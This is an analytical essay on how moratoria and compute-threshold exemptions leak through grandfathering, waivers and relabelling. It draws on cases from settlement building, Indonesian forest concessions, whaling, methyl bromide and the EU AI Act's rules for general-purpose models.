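# How pauses and compute-threshold exemptions leak in practice

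## What a pause restricts and what counts as leakage

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop on a defined class of activity. Governments have paused nuclear tests, commercial whaling and mining in Antarctica. Biologists have paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments, and in 2026 several AI developers paused parts of their own work. A pause leaks when activity it was meant to stop continues under an exemption, under another name, in another country or in secret. Much of this leakage depends on how the pause is drafted.

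### The parts of a pause

*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) reviews twelve historical cases and defines a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. When it ends, the authorities may ban the activity for good, let it resume, or let it resume under controls. In arms control the word can have a narrower sense. *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2024) uses it to mean a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities, which excludes any pause that one party imposes on another.

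Herzog and Parson name three basic parts of a pause: the scope, the actors and the conditions for ending. Finding where a pause leaks also requires looking at the start date and the exceptions, because activity gets through both.

Defining the restricted activity is the hardest part of writing a pause. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate modification of the global climate. All eighteen covered large-scale deployment, but they differed on what else to restrict. Some set limits by method, some by physical scale, and some by the purpose of the research, and the strictest would have suspended even the smallest field experiment. Purpose makes a poor boundary because the same experiment can have more than one. Researchers in Russia and the United States had already carried out small aerosol experiments that served both ordinary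 atmospheric science and climate engineering.

Pauses also differ in whom they bind. A group that binds only itself can usually hold its members only by persuasion, while an outside authority may control money or law. Even a binding pause can leave some members unbound. *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area?* (Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron, 2025) points out that members of the International Whaling Commission can opt out of its 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, and that some have.

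The start date separates new projects from those already under way, and it matters most where an industry already exists. Whalers had worked commercially for over a century before the whaling moratorium. By contrast, when the parties to a 2018 agreement renounced commercial fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean, nobody had ever fished there commercially, so they had no existing fleet to accommodate.

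Exceptions are activities that the rule leaves out, such as scientific research. The last part is the condition for ending, which can be a date, an outside event, a vote, or a combination of these. The Arctic agreement runs for 16 years from 2021 and then renews automatically every five years unless a party objects. Singh and colleagues argue that the terms of a pause must be specific enough for its members to tell when they can lift it. Without such terms, an observer cannot tell work a firm has postponed from work it has given up.

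### What leakage is, and what it is not

The term "leakage" is most familiar from climate policy. IPCC (2007), the fourth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, defined carbon leakage as the rise in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the fall in emissions inside those countries. Leakage occurs, for example, when a factory closes in a country with strict rules and reopens in one with lax rules. It also occurs when some countries burn less fuel, which lowers the world price and leads other countries to burn more.

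*Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry*, a special report from the same panel, uses "leakage" to cover indirect effects on carbon storage "at another place or time". It adds that the image of a dripping pipe is misleading, because the flows can be large and predictable. After Thailand banned logging in 1989, much of the logging moved to Myanmar and Cambodia.

For pauses in general, leakage is activity that a pause was meant to stop and that continues, moves or gives way to an equivalent. Leakage can be lawful, though people often confuse it with rule-breaking. A laboratory that runs a forbidden experiment in secret causes leakage, and so does one that runs the same experiment lawfully under a waiver. Lawful leakage has been measured in banking. British regulators set a minimum for each bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses. *Does Macro-Pru Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and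 Wieladek, 2012) examines what happened when regulators raised these minimums. The banks subject to them, which were UK-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, lent less. The British branches of foreign banks, which the requirements did not cover, lent more and offset about a third of the initial reduction in lending.

An activity exempted from a pause counts as leakage only if it brings about what the pause was meant to prevent. In 2008, for example, the parties to the London Convention and its Protocol, the treaties on dumping waste at sea, agreed to allow ocean fertilization only for legitimate scientific research. (Ocean fertilization means adding nutrients to seawater so that plankton grow and take up carbon.) If the aim was to hold off large schemes until scientists could judge them, small experiments serve that aim, but a large scheme that its backers describe as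 research would be leakage even if the wording allowed it. Similarly, a pause on training more powerful AI models might exempt test runs that probe the safeguards of existing models. Those runs would be leakage only if they produced a more powerful model.

A pause that nobody adopted cannot leak. In 2006 some states pressed the United Nations General Assembly for a moratorium on bottom trawling (fishing with nets dragged along the seabed) but failed to get one. Singh and colleagues counted 32 states that had called for a pause, moratorium or ban on deep seabed mining by August 2024, yet the July 2025 session of the International Seabed Authority ended without one, according to Common Dreams' *Governments Fail to 'Rise to the Moment' as Seabed Meeting Ends* (2025). These failures to agree don't show how well an agreed pause would have held. A pause that was adopted can leak even if it is not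 legally binding. In 1969 the General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution, by 62 votes to 28 with 28 abstentions, that told states to refrain from exploiting the international seabed until an international regime existed. Any exploitation in defiance of that resolution would have been leakage.

### How developers build and measure a large AI model

Measuring leakage requires a way to quantify activity. For AI, this is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

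A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a fixed architecture. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a computer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the model in short pieces called tokens, adjusting the parameters a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on smaller sets of chosen examples, applies reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, and trains the model to use tools. Inference is the use of the trained model, in which each prompt starts a new calculation but the parameters do not change.

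Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of compute to the distance a car has covered and the chip's performance to the car's speed. One way to calculate the total is therefore to multiply speed by time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, do this for the Nvidia A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, and find that it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in one week.

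The other way starts from the design of the model. For each token the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four operations more. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would require about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This would take 4,000 A100s about eight weeks at their rated speed, and longer in practice, since chips do not sustain that speed throughout a run. The total is about 20 times the 3 × 10^23 FLOP that Pistillo and colleagues cite for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

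There is no agreed standard for which stages to include when counting training compute. Pistillo and colleagues note that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and post-training, though the EU's AI Act counts compute cumulatively. Heim and Koessler prefer to count pretraining alone. Post-training usually added about 1% to the total and, in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model, about 14%. They also think it impractical to re-measure a model each time someone fine-tunes it. Their percentages date from 2024 and may well be too low now, given developers' later use of reinforcement learning.

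Leaving out post-training could do a lot of harm to a pause, though it may do little to a rule that only decides which models regulators look at. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, so even the low end of that range exceeds a year's growth. A 12-month pause on pretraining alone might therefore slow the growth of capabilities very little if developers found new post-training gains during the year, beyond those they already used.

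For inference, GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a trillionth of what its training took. But a response contains many tokens, and running a model for hundreds of millions of users can eventually take far more compute than training it did. A pause on training alone isn't meant to restrict inference, so none of this compute counts as leakage.

### The leakage rate

The size of the leak is a simple fraction:

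Leakage rate = leaked activity ÷ activity the pause was meant to stop

Suppose a country pauses the training of large AI models for 12 months, and its developers would otherwise have done 100 units of such training in that time. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What became of the planned training | Units | Leaked? | Broke the rule at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued because it began before the cut-off date (grandfathered) | 25 | Yes | No |
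| Went ahead by case-by-case permission (waived) | 10 | Yes | No |
| Went ahead under a description outside the definition (re-labelled) | 10 | Yes | No |
| Went ahead in runs resized to fit below a threshold | 10 | Yes | No |
| Went ahead in secret | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Moved abroad | 10 | Yes | No |
| Did not take place | 30 | No | No |

Seventy units leaked and 30 stopped, so the leakage rate is 70%. Only 5 of the leaked units broke the rule at home. If inspectors had caught and stopped all 5, the rate would have fallen to 65%. The other 65 units either fell outside the wording of the pause or moved abroad, so better domestic inspection would not have stopped them.

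The arithmetic assumes that the resized runs are equivalent to the ones they replaced and that the waived training was ordinary training. If a smaller run yields a weaker model, only part of that run should count. If 5 of those 10 waived units had gone to safety tests that the pause was meant to make room for, they would be subtracted from both the numerator and the denominator, leaving 65 out of 95, or 68%.

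The denominator causes more trouble because it describes what would have happened without the pause, which nobody can observe. Climate researchers face the same difficulty. *Leakage effect*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, measures emission cuts against a baseline. Developers who expect a pause have some reason to overstate their plans. If they had claimed 140 units and the same 70 had gone ahead, the leakage rate would have been 50%, with no change in what anyone did.

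Carbon leakage figures are not comparable with this rate, because the IPCC divides the increase abroad by the reduction at home. In the example, training fell by 40 units at home (30 stopped and 10 moved) and rose by 10 abroad, so leakage is 25% by the carbon formula. That formula does not count the 60 units that continued at home as leakage. In a case like this, both measures pass 100% at the same point, when total activity exceeds what it would have been without the restriction. For carbon, according to the IPCC, that would mean higher global emissions.

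### Work postponed until the pause ends

Training that a developer postpones until after a pause should not count as leakage, even if leakage includes effects at another time. A pause is meant to delay training, and if postponed training counted, even a perfectly observed pause would have a leakage rate of 100% as soon as the work resumed.

Leakage depends on the developer's pace after the pause. If a developer that trains 100 units a year does nothing during a 12-month pause and then returns to 100 units a year, it stays a year behind where it would have been, and nothing has leaked. If it trains 150 units a year instead, it recovers half the lost ground in the first year and the rest by the end of the second. The 50 extra units each year are leakage, provided that the developer would have kept to its old pace without the pause.

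Where activity was already growing, the old pace means the old rate of growth. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in the year before a one-year pause and planned to quadruple the figure each year, to 4 × 10^25 and then to 1.6 × 10^26. After the pause, it could resume at 4 × 10^25, a year behind schedule. It could also skip that run and train the 1.6 × 10^26 model on the original date, in which case the whole delay has leaked away. Even then, nobody had the intermediate model during the pause, and if the purpose was to give regulators time to finish a set of safety rules, they had that time.

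## Projects already under way when the pause begins

Most pauses begin while some projects are half finished. Drafters usually let projects that began before a cut-off date continue under the old rules, which is called grandfathering. For example, the 1972 agreement that froze Soviet and American missile launchers let both countries finish the ones they were already building.

One reason is the money already spent. Suppose a house costs $100,000 to build and will sell for $120,000. If a ban arrives before work begins, the builder loses the expected profit of $20,000. If it arrives after the builder has spent $80,000, the builder loses that money too, for a total of $100,000. A temporary stop costs less than a ban in both cases, but a half-built house still ties up money and may deteriorate.

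Owners with that much at stake may go to court. When Israel stopped new building in its West Bank settlements in 2009, the Legal Forum for the Land of Israel (2009) petitioned the Supreme Court against the decision, arguing that it was likely to do serious harm to citizens' assets. Such owners also make effective opponents because they know what they stand to lose, while many people who would have started later don't yet know that the pause will affect them. An exemption for existing projects can therefore win the votes a pause needs. Some exempt owners may even welcome a pause that keeps out new competitors.

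When a pause exempts projects already under way, people hurry to start before the cut-off, argue about what "started" means, and have a reason to keep old projects going longer because they cannot begin new ones.

### Israel's settlement freeze

On 25 November 2009 the Israeli cabinet suspended new permits and new housing construction in the settlements for ten months, in the hope of restarting peace talks. *Statement by PM Netanyahu on the Cabinet Decision to suspend new construction* (Netanyahu, 2009) lists what would continue: construction already under way, schools, synagogues and other public buildings, security infrastructure, and all building in Jerusalem. The next day the defence minister approved 28 public buildings, most of them schools, according to the news agency JTA.

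Settlers expected the freeze because the United States had been pressing for one for months. Peace Now, an Israeli group that opposes settlement construction, accused them of starting as many homes as possible so they would count as existing construction. The Jerusalem Post's *Peace Now: Accelerated construction has begun on 800 settlement homes in 3 months* reports the group's figure of more than 800 homes in three months. Official figures are consistent with a rush but don't prove one. The Jerusalem Post's *CBS report* (2010) gives the quarterly housing starts that Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics first published for 2009: 342, 321, 447 and 593. The last quarter was the highest even though the freeze covered all of December. Builders started 377 more homes in the second half of the year than in the first.

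Some of that increase came from 492 homes that the defence minister had authorised that autumn. The head of the settlers' council said these were old projects whose permits had been delayed. The total for 2009 was also lower than for 2008. The rush probably brought forward a few hundred homes at most.

The authorities counted a home as started if it had foundations, so work could continue on about 3,000 homes and had to stop on the rest. This gave builders a reason to lay foundations early. Lazaroff's *Peace Now: Building outside Green Line outpaces that within* reports a Peace Now monitor's claim that builders in nine settlements had made fake foundations. The settlers' council dismissed the group's claims as inaccurate. Peace Now also put the number of homes under construction at 3,492, about 500 more than the government did.

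Estimates of how well the freeze worked differ widely between sources. Peace Now's *Intensive construction in every other settlement* cites official figures of only 50 starts from January to September 2010, less than 4% of the roughly 1,440 expected at the 2009 rate. But Peace Now (2010) counted 603 starts in the first eight months of the freeze, about half the usual number. The government had approved 141 of these as exceptions, and Peace Now classed the other 462 as violations. The official statistics leave out illegal construction, while Peace Now's count includes many caravans and other semi-permanent buildings.

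Neither count of starts includes the homes that the freeze exempted. Builders completed 1,175 homes in the first nine months of 2010, only 21% fewer than in the same months of 2009 (Lazaroff, 2010). Peace Now estimated that 1,600 homes would have been started in ten months without a freeze. Adding the 3,000 exempt homes gives a total of 4,600. If the freeze was meant to stop building in general, and not just new starts, its leakage rate was 65% before any violation. This figure is rough because it counts a nearly finished home the same as one with only a foundation.

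When the freeze ended in September 2010, settlers feared another. A senior official of their council told Ynetnews that they aimed to lay as many foundations as possible, so that building could continue through a renewed freeze. Peace Now counted 1,712 housing starts in about three months. About 480 of those homes would have been started anyway at the 2009 rate, so settlers made up about 1,230, or three-quarters, of the 1,600 starts missed during the freeze, rather than all of them, as Peace Now concluded. Some of those extra homes would otherwise have been started in the months that followed. Over the first ten months after the freeze, Peace Now counted 2,598 starts, only about 1,000 more than at the 2009 rate.

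Official figures show no lasting catch-up. The table combines the bureau's revised series, from Lazaroff's *CBS: Settler housing starts up by 141.5% this year* (2013), with Peace Now's annual counts, from the Los Angeles Times' *Palestinian leaders outraged over West Bank construction data* (2012).

| Year | Starts, official figures | Starts, Peace Now |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,332 | – |
| 2009 | 1,963 | – |
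| 2010 (freeze until 26 September) | 738 | 1,550 |
| 2011 | 1,108 | over 1,850 |
| 2012 | 1,089 | – |

The low official figures of 2011 and 2012 were not due to the freeze alone. Lazaroff attributes much of the decline to the government's failure to issue tenders for settlement housing during Netanyahu's first two years, which cut building sharply in the three largest settlements.

### Indonesia's forest concessions

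A company can go on clearing forest under one concession for much longer than the year or two it takes to build a house. In 2011 Indonesia stopped granting new concessions for oil palm, timber and logging in primary forest and on peatland, after Norway pledged up to $1 billion for reduced emissions. The moratorium initially covered 69 million hectares, but companies that already held concessions in that area could continue operating.

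*Reductions in emissions from deforestation from Indonesia's moratorium on new oil palm* (Busch, Ferretti-Gallon and colleagues, 2015) estimated how much lower emissions would have been in 2000–2010 if the moratorium had applied throughout that decade. In Mongabay's *Indonesia's moratorium not enough to achieve emissions reduction target* (2015), Busch explained that they studied this earlier period because researchers know which of its concessions a moratorium would have prevented, but not where officials would have granted new ones after 2011.

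According to Busch's summary for the Center for Global Development, a research institute, the moratorium would have cut emissions from deforestation and peat by 213 to 615 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 2.5% to 7.2%. Concessions granted during the decade accounted for only 15% of those emissions. Older concessions, which the moratorium would have exempted, accounted for 21%, and 59% came from land outside both concessions and protected areas, which the moratorium did not address.

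The old concessions therefore produced about 58% of the emissions from all concessions. The exempt share was probably larger by the time the real moratorium began, because the concessions granted between 2000 and 2010 were by then exempt too. Busch and colleagues also assumed that officials had stopped issuing licences completely and ignored any rush for licences beforehand, which makes the policy look more effective. However, they also left out a possible benefit, since the moratorium might have discouraged companies from opening up peatland they already held.

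The exemption matters less the longer a moratorium lasts, because the moratorium blocks more new concessions each year while the number of exempt ones does not grow. Busch calculated that extending the four-year moratorium by two years would more than double the carbon saved, and that extending it to ten years would multiply the saving by six.

Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022), in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, compared how forest cover changed after 2011 inside and outside the moratorium. They divided the country into 144-hectare squares and matched squares inside the moratorium with similar ones outside it, using features such as altitude, distance from roads and earlier forest cover. Forest cover in the two groups had followed slightly different trends before 2011, so their preferred estimate subtracts that earlier difference.

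By 2018 the moratorium had saved 0.7 to 0.9 hectares of dryland forest per map square, or at most 0.65% of the square's area. The total across the moratorium area was 117,000 to 150,000 hectares. The study found no effect on peatland forest, which holds much more carbon.

Grandfathering does not explain this weak result, since Groom and colleagues left existing concessions out of the main comparison. They suggest that companies may not have wanted much of the protected land anyway or, more likely in their view, that clearing continued despite the moratorium. Local governments also moved some land out of the moratorium and then licensed it. Ending the exemption for existing concessions would have saved more forest only if officials had enforced the rule better there than they did elsewhere.

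### When an old power plant becomes a new one

The longest-running dispute over grandfathering concerns a permanent rule, the US Clean Air Act. From 1970, Congress required new power plants and factories to meet strict federal emission standards but left most existing ones under looser rules, expecting them to close eventually. Many owners kept them running for decades.

An existing plant loses its exemption if its owner modifies it in a way that increases its emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency does not count "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" as modification. An owner could therefore replace a plant piece by piece and argue that each job was routine. In 1999 the federal government sued several electricity companies for doing this, and the companies replied that such work was normal in their industry. In 2003 the agency tried to settle the matter with a rule that treated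 a replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the unit's value and met other conditions. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2006.

The economist Robert Stavins argued in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) that stricter rules for new plants slow the replacement of old ones and can, under some conditions, make emissions higher than they would be without regulation. Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz examined the same incentives in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007).

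The incentive should be weaker under a pause, because a company that expects to be able to build again in a year has little reason to spend heavily on an old plant. The incentive grows stronger if the company expects the authorities to renew the pause. Indonesia's moratorium, for example, began as a temporary measure and became permanent in 2019.

### When an old AI model becomes a new one

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risks their models pose. Article 111(3) gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Act sets permanent rules rather than a pause, but a pause that exempted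 existing models would need a similar clause.

The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, calls the delay sensible, given the time and effort that compliance takes. The cut-off depends on when a developer first made a model available in the EU, so a model still in training on 2 August 2025 got no extra time. This gave developers a reason to release models early, but not to start training runs early.

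When a developer updates an exempt model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the update as part of the same model. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run and includes anything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. The guidelines also say that the 2027 deadline covers older models throughout their lives.

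Another law firm, Clifford Chance, concludes in *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) that there is a reasonable argument that a developer keeps the later deadline even if it modifies the model after August 2025. A new large pretraining run would end the extension, because it would create a new model. The Commission applies a different test to companies that modify somebody else's model, which normally take on duties of their own if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Clifford Chance notes that earlier working documents would have applied the one-third test to original developers as well.

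Suppose a developer pretrained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, released it in early 2025, and spends another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning in 2026. On the European Commission's reading, this is still the old model, with a deadline in 2027. If another company had done the same reinforcement learning, it would normally have become responsible for the modified model, because the added compute is equal to half the original compute. Its duties would cover only the modification, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

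The EU AI Act has a stricter test for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 111, most of those already in use when the rules take effect stay exempt only until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". This test resembles the Clean Air Act's rule on modifications and leaves room for the same arguments about what counts as significant.

The Commission's broad definition of a model does limited harm under the Act, because the exemption expires in 2027 and most of the duties concern paperwork. The same definition could do much more harm in a pause that exempted existing models, because developers could spend the whole pause making those models more capable through post-training. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

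### Is the exemption a price worth paying?

The case for accepting grandfathering rests on four premises:

1. Without the exemption, the pause would not be adopted, or would be adopted much later.
2. The exempt projects are a fixed stock that shrinks as people finish them.
3. The new projects that the pause prevents matter more than the old ones it spares.
4. No cheaper concession would win over the same opponents.

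If all four claims are true, refusing the exemption would be a mistake. The claim about votes is hard to check, because opponents have reason to exaggerate how strongly they will resist. In Israel the exemption did not win over the settlers' council, which called the cabinet's decision illegitimate and held an emergency meeting to organise a campaign against it. The exemption may still have helped win votes in the cabinet.

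The estimated benefit of Indonesia's pause grew rapidly with time, which gives some support to the idea that the stock of projects already under way shrinks. But a rush to start projects before a pause enlarges that stock, and repairs can keep older facilities running long afterwards, as they did with American power stations. A short pause may also end before the stock has shrunk much. After eight months of the Israeli freeze, Peace Now still counted some 2,000 homes under construction, most of them begun before the freeze.

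Whether new projects matter more than those already under way depends on the field. One new house is much like another, but AI training compute has grown so fast that a run in progress when a pause begins may well be the largest so far. The runs that the pause prevents would have been even larger, but developers might not have finished any of them within six months. A six-month pause that exempts runs in progress could therefore stop almost nothing.

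The obvious alternative concession is compensation, which costs much less for a pause than for a ban. The builder in the earlier example would lose $100,000 if the half-built house were never finished. If the builder only had to wait ten months, interest at 6% on the $80,000 already spent would come to $4,000. Contract penalties and damage to the building would add to that. A large AI developer's costs could be enormous, though it could use its chips for other work during the pause.

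The argument for grandfathering is good when a pause lasts years and the exempt projects finish quickly. It is poor when a pause lasts a few months, because exempt projects can run for the whole pause and their owners would lose relatively little by waiting.

### Earlier cut-offs, expiry dates and registers

Drafters can discourage a rush by choosing a cut-off date that has already passed. The soy moratorium in the Brazilian Amazon, for instance, exempts land that farmers cleared before a fixed date. If Israel had exempted only homes begun before July 2009, builders would have had to stop work on up to 1,040 homes begun in the second half of that year, according to the figures first published. That is about a third of the 3,000 that were allowed to continue. But many of those builders had only followed the law as it stood, and stopping them would have given them better grounds to sue. A fairer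 date is the day the authorities first publicly propose the pause, because anyone who starts after that has had warning.

An expiry date on an exemption deals with the opposite problem, old projects that never end. Article 111(3) has one, and so does a newer clause of the same article. The newer clause covers systems already on the market that generate text, images or sound, and gives their makers until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate set of duties. The Clean Air Act set no general date by which old plants had to meet the standards for new ones. An expiry date only helps a pause if it falls well before the pause ends. In a ten-month freeze on building, a two-year limit on the exemption for existing sites would have no effect.

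Both remedies need a reliable record of what existed at the start, and Israel had no record that everyone accepted. Besides the government's 3,000 homes and Peace Now's 3,492, a briefing reposted in Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *The Settlement Freeze* gives two other totals: about 2,500, which the US State Department attributed to Israeli data, and 2,895, from the Central Bureau of Statistics. The highest and lowest figures differ by nearly 1,000 homes, about half a year's starts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Peace Now: Settler construction is coming back strong* (2010), nobody published a full count of the homes on which work had stopped. In Indonesia, Busch complained that researchers lacked complete data on where concessions were and when they had been granted.

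A register would have taken little effort compared with the disputes it could have settled. For buildings, it could consist of dated aerial photographs. For AI, the European Commission has already asked for much of the information needed. It expected developers to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025 if they had trained, were training or planned to train one of the most capable models for release after that date, and to include an estimate of the compute involved. A register for a pause should also treat the planned compute as a limit. Otherwise a developer could begin a small run before the cut-off and enlarge it afterwards, much as a builder could lay a foundation and decide later what to build on it.

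## Exemptions and waivers granted during a pause

An exception can stay open for as long as the pause lasts, unlike a half-finished project, which eventually ends. An exemption is part of the rule itself, so anyone who fits its description can go ahead without asking. A waiver is permission granted case by case to an applicant who would otherwise have to stop. Official names don't always follow this distinction. For instance, the "critical-use exemptions" for the pesticide methyl bromide are waivers.

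How much leaks through an exception depends largely on who decides that it applies, what test they use, whether the total is limited, and whether outsiders can see the decisions. The moratorium on commercial whaling and the phase-out of methyl bromide differ on most of these points.

### Lawful whaling under the moratorium

The International Whaling Commission's moratorium took effect in the 1985/86 Antarctic season. Under the whaling convention, members could opt out by formally objecting in time, as Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did. Peru later withdrew its objection. Japan also withdrew its objection, after the United States threatened to shut the Japanese fleet out of valuable fishing grounds. Iceland did not object, but it left the commission in 1992 and later rejoined with a reservation against the moratorium. Other members dispute that reservation.

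Article VIII of the convention also lets any government give its own nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". The rest of the convention, including the moratorium, does not apply to whales killed under such a permit. The government must report the permit to the commission but does not need its consent. The article calls for processing the carcasses as far as practicable, so the meat can be sold.

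Indigenous hunters in Alaska, Greenland, the Russian Far East and St Vincent and the Grenadines may also hunt, within catch limits that the commission sets.

The table adds up the figures in the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* for selected years, counting each Antarctic season under the year it began. The total excludes aboriginal hunts, which the moratorium was never meant to stop.

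| Year | Under objection | Scientific permits | Under reservation | Japan, after leaving | Total | Aboriginal hunts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | – | – | 6,361 | 357 |
| 1990 | 0 | 332 | – | – | 332 | 321 |
| 1995 | 218 | 540 | – | – | 758 | 323 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | – | – | 1,921 | 389 |
| 2014 | 736 | 196 | 161 | – | 1,093 | 355 |
| 2018 | 454 | 640 | 152 | – | 1,246 | 307 |
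| 2022 | 581 | – | 148 | 270 | 999 | 365 |

Japan moved from one exception to another. It caught 2,769 whales under its objection in 1986, stopped whaling on that basis after 1987, and sent its first research fleet to the Antarctic in the 1987/88 season. *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, by the conservation group WWF, counts 840 whales that Japan killed under permits in the 31 years before the moratorium, about 27 a year. From 1987 to 2019, Japan killed 17,637, more than 530 a year. Iceland also used permits, killing about 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989 and exporting most of the products to Japan, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a campaign report by the Environmental Investigation Agency.

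Japan's research hunt still replaced only part of the catch the country had given up. It took 241 whales in 1988, less than a tenth of the 1986 catch, and peaked at 1,243 in 2005, or 45% of the 1986 catch.

Whalers from all countries killed an average of about 1,030 whales a year from 1988 to 2022, excluding aboriginal hunts. If the catch would have stayed at its 1986 level without the moratorium, the leakage rate was 16%. That is probably too low, because whaling might well have shrunk anyway. Norway killed about 2,000 minke whales a year before the moratorium, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, but has averaged about 510 since it resumed commercial whaling in 1993, even though its objection frees it from the moratorium. Iceland's whalers caught 152 whales in 2018, none in 2019 or 2020, and one in 2021, although the country's reservation to the moratorium hadn't changed.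 If the worldwide catch would have fallen to 2,000 a year without a moratorium, the leakage rate was about half, and the moratorium still saved nearly a thousand whales a year.

### Australia v. Japan

In 2010 Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over JARPA II, Japan's second Antarctic research programme. Australia argued that the programme was commercial whaling in disguise (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2014). Japan replied that the whaling convention left the decision to the government issuing the permit.

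In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held that whether a hunt is for scientific research cannot depend simply on what the government granting the permit believes. The court declined to define scientific research and did not adopt Australia's four proposed criteria. It asked whether the Japanese programme's design and conduct were a reasonable way to achieve its stated aims, so it did not have to establish Japan's motives. Selling the meat did not by itself count against the programme, because Article VIII of the whaling convention provides for processing the carcasses.

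The Court ruled by twelve votes to four that JARPA II failed the test. It accepted that the programme broadly involved research, but found that the planned and actual catches did not fit the aims. Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a season, partly to study competition between the species. In nine seasons it caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and in 2012/13 it caught only 103 minkes. Japan blamed protest ships for much of the shortfall, but it never revised its aims or targets to match. It also had not seriously examined whether it could rely less on lethal methods. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* lists the alternatives Australia proposed, including satellite tags and small tissue samples from live whales. The Court also found that the programme had produced little science given the roughly 3,600 minke whales it killed.

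The Court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and issue no more for that programme. But Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, points out that the judgment did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific, rule out new research programmes, or stop Norway and Iceland from whaling. The judgment also came late. Japan had already run JARPA II for five seasons when Australia sued, and it killed another 794 whales in the Antarctic while the case was pending.

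Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. It then issued permits for a new programme and caught 333 to 335 whales there in each of the next four seasons, compared with an average of 435 under JARPA II. In 2015 it also stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine living resources, which made a second case of this kind much harder to bring.

Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed openly commercial whaling. Its catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 to 307 in 2020, entirely because it stopped hunting in the Antarctic. Its North Pacific catch hardly changed, going from 306 to 307. By leaving, Japan also gave up its right to issue permits under Article VIII.

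### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, a toxic gas used to kill pests in soil, buildings and cargo, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, developed countries had to end most uses by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. This phase-out is permanent, but a pause could allow the same kinds of exception.

Farmers who still wanted the gas for a forbidden use had to persuade their government to request an exemption for them. In the United States, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, the agency invited applications every year. The government reviewed them and sent a request to the treaty's members, and the agency issued a rule once the members agreed. Each round took up to three years.

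The members had set the test in 1997. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a use is critical only if going without the gas would significantly disrupt the market and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. The country must also minimise emissions, use existing stocks first and research substitutes.

A committee of specialists, who must declare their interests, checks each request and may recommend all of it, part of it or nothing. The parties to the treaty make the final decision. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) lists the amounts by country and year. The table gives the totals, and its final row comes from the parties' decision for 2025.

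| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2017 | 341 | 290 |
| 2022 | 44 | 44 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

Some governments got much less than they asked for. Argentina, for example, requested 245 tonnes for 2015 and got 134. But the decline came mostly from governments asking for less. Their requests fell by 97% between 2005 and 2014, probably in part because they had to reapply every year and show progress on substitutes each time. The last waiver, for 2025, went to a strawberry nursery in Canada, and no country applied in 2026.

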